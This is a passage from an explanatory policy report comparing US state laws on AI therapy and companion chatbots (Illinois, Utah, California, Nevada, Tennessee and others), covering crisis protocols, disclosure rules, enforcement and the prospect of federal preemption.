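The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside the ban because the company doesn't market it as a therapist. The maker of a chatbot built for mental health support, such as Ash, has a weaker case. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Ash was turning away users in Illinois. The company complained to them that the law had banned apps like Ash and left alone the chatbots that lawmakers had meant to regulate. The company has an interest in making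 that complaint, but the wording of the exemption gives the complaint some support.

Therapists in Illinois may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the patient's written consent if the software works from a recorded session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy. A psychologist therefore could not give a patient a chatbot to use between sessions, even if she read every message. Suicidal thinking is a mental state, so on a plain reading she also could not use software to flag suicidal messages from her patients, a safeguard the AMA wants every chatbot to have.

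The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Legislators presumably meant to spare psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but read literally, the act would stop them from offering therapy at all. No court is likely to accept that reading. The act's ban also applies to chatbots that the FDA has authorised.

### Utah's rules for chatbots that stay legal

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), usually called H.B. 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. It applies only if the company claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law exempts chatbots that only deliver scripted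 exercises or only match users with human therapists.

A disclaimer does not exempt a chatbot from this definition if reasonable people would still believe the chatbot could help them. The AMA wants a similar test, based on function, for medical devices. The definition could even cover ChatGPT, and the argument for covering it becomes stronger as more people rely on it for their mental health.

The law turns several of the AMA's requests into duties:

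| Subject | What Utah requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The chatbot must state that it is AI before first use, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks |
| Data | The company may not sell or share users' health information or messages, with narrow exceptions such as a request from a health care provider to which the user consents |
| Advertising | The chatbot must label advertisements and disclose sponsors; the company may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements, except to decide whether to promote the chatbot itself |
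| Penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make the company give up money it earned by breaking the law |

The disclosure rule interrupts people far less than New York's reminder every three hours. The advertising rule would let a company show the woman with insomnia an ad for a sleep supplement only if her messages had not influenced the choice of ad.

None of these duties concerns suicide, and crisis procedures appear only in an optional part of the law, which gives companies a defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harm, how the company responds to an acute risk, and how it puts users' safety ahead of profit. The company must also describe tests, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its chatbot poses "no greater risk" than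 therapy with a licensed human.

That standard is demanding, and the law does not quantify it. A company could measure how often its chatbot missed a simulated crisis, but it would need the same figure for therapists for comparison, which the law does not provide.

The legal defence offered as a reward is also narrower than short summaries of the law suggest. It applies only to actions under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful and unprofessional conduct, such as practising without a licence. It does not protect a company that sells users' messages or hides an advertisement. Even so, Utah encourages much of the testing and monitoring that the AMA wants without first deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device.

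### California's crisis protocol

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or S.B. 243, became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition includes what a system is capable of, a general-purpose chatbot with a memory may qualify even if its maker never called it a companion. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and simple smart speakers.

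An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. For adults, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. Children's advocates found that test vague, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), while the chief executive of Headspace, which has its own mental health chatbot, called the law a "reasonable balance".

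A user who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This right is stronger than any in the Illinois or Utah laws.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and California will publish the figures. These will be the first public statistics of their kind, but readers could easily misread them. In the earlier example of a million users, a detector with 99% specificity would flag 11,410 people, and one with 99.9% specificity would flag about 2,400. The company with the worse detector would report nearly five times as many referrals, although both would find the same 1,425 people at risk. The state would learn much more if companies also had to estimate how many of their referrals were correct and how many at-risk users they missed.

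Other states have since tried to improve on this model. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require AI disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, also requires the chatbot to provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the crisis number. The case of Adam Raine suggests that this requirement is badly needed. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to escalate repeated or severe cases.

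Connecticut prohibits companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. These include "offering mental health services", with tightly defined exceptions. Since almost any modern chatbot is capable of something that resembles counselling, the law could effectively ban companion chatbots for minors.

California has gone further for children. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows a child who suffers actual harm to sue, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf. The audits come closer to the AMA's request for age-appropriate testing than anything in the GUARD Act or the KIDS Act.

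### The seven states said to ban AI therapy

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November. The laws differ so much that the headline is misleading. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, sets out what most of them prohibit, and Tobey and colleagues cover the others more briefly:

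| State | What the law prohibits | Ban on AI therapy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Nearly the same, in wording close to that of Illinois | Yes |
| Vermont | Offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | Yes |
| Nevada | Claiming that an AI system is a therapist or doctor; offering one "specifically programmed" to do a mental health professional's work | Yes for purpose-built chatbots, probably not for general-purpose ones |
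| Maine | At least some claims that a chatbot is a mental health professional or can provide professional care | Not on that basis alone |
| Colorado | Claims that a companion chatbot is a licensed professional, from 2027 | No, only a limit on claims |
| Tennessee | Advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one | No, only a limit on claims |

Three of the seven are clearly bans, and Nevada's law comes close. It took effect on 1 July 2025 and carries the largest penalty Moen lists, up to $15,000 per violation. It also stops schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care. But a general-purpose chatbot is not "specifically programmed" for therapy, so OpenAI could probably keep offering ChatGPT in Nevada as long as neither the company nor the chatbot claimed ChatGPT was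 a therapist.

Tennessee's law is less than a page long. Healthcare Law Insights reports that it took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. A company could sell Tennesseans a chatbot to talk to about their depression, as long as it did not present the chatbot as doing a professional's job. Violations cost $5,000 each, and LexBlog notes that private individuals can sue, so this narrow rule may be among the easiest to enforce.

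Colorado's place on the list is hard to justify from its companion chatbot law. That law restricts chatbots from claiming certain professions, including dietitian and attorney, but does not limit the subjects they may discuss. Neither Moen nor Tobey and colleagues list a separate Colorado law on AI therapy. The list omits Delaware, which Tobey and colleagues group with Maine and Tennessee.

### The veto of S.B. 903

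California came close to joining the states with a ban. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written S.B. 243, introduced S.B. 903 in January 2026. The April version resembled the Illinois act. *Mental health professionals* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, describes a ban on offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals could have used AI only for limited administrative or supporting tasks. Padilla's office later described the bill as a ban on offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot.

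The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes were well above the two thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one for more than 40 years. The two-year session ended on 30 November, so supporters will need a new bill.

Newsom has objected to sweeping restrictions on chatbots before. In October 2025, hours after signing S.B. 243, he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or discuss sex. He objected that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use, according to Newsday. That objection may not explain his veto of S.B. 903, which applied to therapy for people of all ages.

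### How many laws there are

Published counts of the 2026 bills range from about 100 to several hundred. The lowest, almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states, is from *AI Chatbots* (2026) by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a body of the state legislature. *AI Chatbots* gives 16 as both the number of bills signed into law and the number of states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. These totals could be equal, but they need not be, because a state can pass more than one law.

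Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has a higher count of nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Its page description still gives the older figure of nearly 100, so much of the difference probably comes from when the bills were counted. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action Remains Uncertain* (2026) cites a far larger count of 464 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures. That count goes back to 2025 and includes bills on AI in areas such as health care, many of which are unrelated to chatbots.

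Tobey and colleagues count 12 state laws on companion chatbots and at least eight on mental health chatbots. Rhode Island has one of each, so the best available total for laws already passed is at least 20 in 19 states as of September 2026. Five date from 2025, which leaves about 15 from 2026, close to the Virginia figure. Moen counts 18 laws in 16 states, but he included only those he could read in an official text.

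The kinds of chatbots that state laws cover matter more than the number of laws. The Virginia commission concluded that policymakers should not separate "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. Most companion laws make that separation, but Tobey and colleagues found five exceptions, in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. These laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, except those with business or other narrow uses.

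### Enforcement and early effects

Nine of the 12 companion laws take effect only in 2027, so nobody can yet know whether they work. California's law is less than a year old, and its first public reports are due next summer. The laws in force longest, in Utah, Nevada and Illinois, let state agencies impose fines, and those agencies may investigate for months before the public learns of it.

Some of the best-known state cases against chatbot companies come from three states outside the 19 that have chatbot laws. Pennsylvania and Kentucky have both sued the maker of Character.AI, with Kentucky relying on its ordinary consumer protection law. In June 2026 PYMNTS reported that Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging in part that a gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. States evidently don't need a special statute to sue over a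 chatbot that deceives people. They are more likely to need one for duties that no older law imposes, such as keeping a crisis protocol or submitting to an audit.

Ash's withdrawal from Illinois is a real effect, but it is hard to tell whether it helped anyone. Some people who lost access may have found a therapist, while others may have moved to ChatGPT or gone without. A researcher could compare calls to 988 and emergency department visits in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana before and after August 2025, but Ash probably had too few users for any effect to stand out from the ordinary variation in those figures. A survey of its former users would be cheaper and more informative.

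### What preemption would do

Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law. Congress can also specify in a statute how much state law it means to displace. It can set minimum standards and let states add stricter rules, or it can prohibit stricter state rules.

Suppose a 16-year-old in Oregon tells a chatbot that she wants to die, sees the 988 number and keeps writing about suicide. The KIDS Act would require only the crisis number. Oregon could still require additional intervention if the federal law set a floor, but if it set a ceiling, the company could stop at the number. A ceiling broad enough to displace every state law "relating to" chatbots and suicide could also remove Oregon's protection for a 30-year-old without replacing it, because the chatbot rules in the KIDS Act protect only under-17s.

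Frank Pallone, who helped negotiate the KIDS Act, called it a floor, meaning that states could set stricter rules. If the courts agree, the state laws would survive, and companies would have to meet both federal and state rules. H.R. 7985, the House bill against impersonating professionals, would also leave stricter state laws in force. The broader proposal that Senate negotiators discussed in September would override state AI laws and is the bigger threat to the laws in Illinois, Utah and California.

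The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered onerous. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and states that kept them could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal statute.

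The order has probably still influenced legislation. It made an exception for child safety, and the Virginia commission reports that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. A White House framework of March 2026 also endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content, according to PYMNTS. A state that wants to avoid conflict with the federal government therefore has good reason to limit its law to minors, even though people in their twenties are among the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support.

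### One national standard or stronger state rules

A company that offers one chatbot nationwide already faces a confusing set of state duties. It must repeat its AI notice every three hours in New York, but only for known minors in California. In Utah, it may have to repeat the notice after a user has been away for a week. From 2027, it will have to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages in Colorado, and sometimes in Georgia. A large company can hire lawyers to track these rules, but a small developer of purpose-built chatbots may leave the stricter states. Some supporters of state laws would also prefer one standard. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's companion chatbot law, told reporters that national rules would be better for consistency, "but we can't wait".

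The burden of complying with different state laws is real but easy to exaggerate. Most of the rules can be combined, so a company can adopt the strictest version of each everywhere. A chatbot that discloses that it is AI at the start, repeats this every three hours and answers truthfully when asked would meet most of the disclosure rules. Bans are different because a company that wants to offer AI therapy must either put a licensed human in charge to comply with the Illinois act or leave the state.

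Existing device law could make that conflict worse. If the FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression, its maker might argue that Illinois could no longer ban it. Since 1976, federal law has barred states from adding to or departing from the FDA's safety requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this bar to lawsuits over a device that had passed the FDA's strictest form of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed similar suits over a device that went through a quicker review. A chatbot's protection from state law could therefore depend on which form of review its maker used. Illinois could reply that it was regulating who may practise therapy, as states have always done, rather than the safety of a device. Congress should settle this in advance, and a chatbot shown to work in clinical trials is the best candidate for an exception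 to state bans.

For other chatbots, the case for letting states go further is stronger. Congress has passed no chatbot law, and most of the rules that protect adults come from the states. The Virginia commission points to social media, where companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm and legislators acted too late. Differences between states could also show which rules work. Oregon's rule for repeated suicidal messages may save lives or merely annoy people, and a national ceiling set now would prevent anyone from finding out. Such comparisons depend on states collecting comparable data, which they mostly do not yet require.

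NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes lobbying for exemptions. This lobbying could weaken both state and federal law, because a company that gets the definition it wants in several states can then present it to Congress as the national consensus.

A federal floor with common definitions would probably provide most of the benefit of a single standard. Congress could define "mental health chatbot," "crisis referral" and "serious incident," and require companies to report in the same format in every state. States could still set stricter duties, but companies would no longer have to work out whether a product classified as a companion chatbot in Iowa was classified differently in Oregon.

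In the requests it published with its April letters, the AMA did not ask Congress to preempt state laws or to preserve them. It would probably resist a law that weakened states' control over who may practise medicine, because it is a federation that includes state medical societies and its members work under state licences. But the conditional ban it proposed would conflict with stricter state laws. If Congress enacted that ban as a minimum standard, a chatbot that passed FDA review could reach patients in Tennessee while Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont sued to keep it out.
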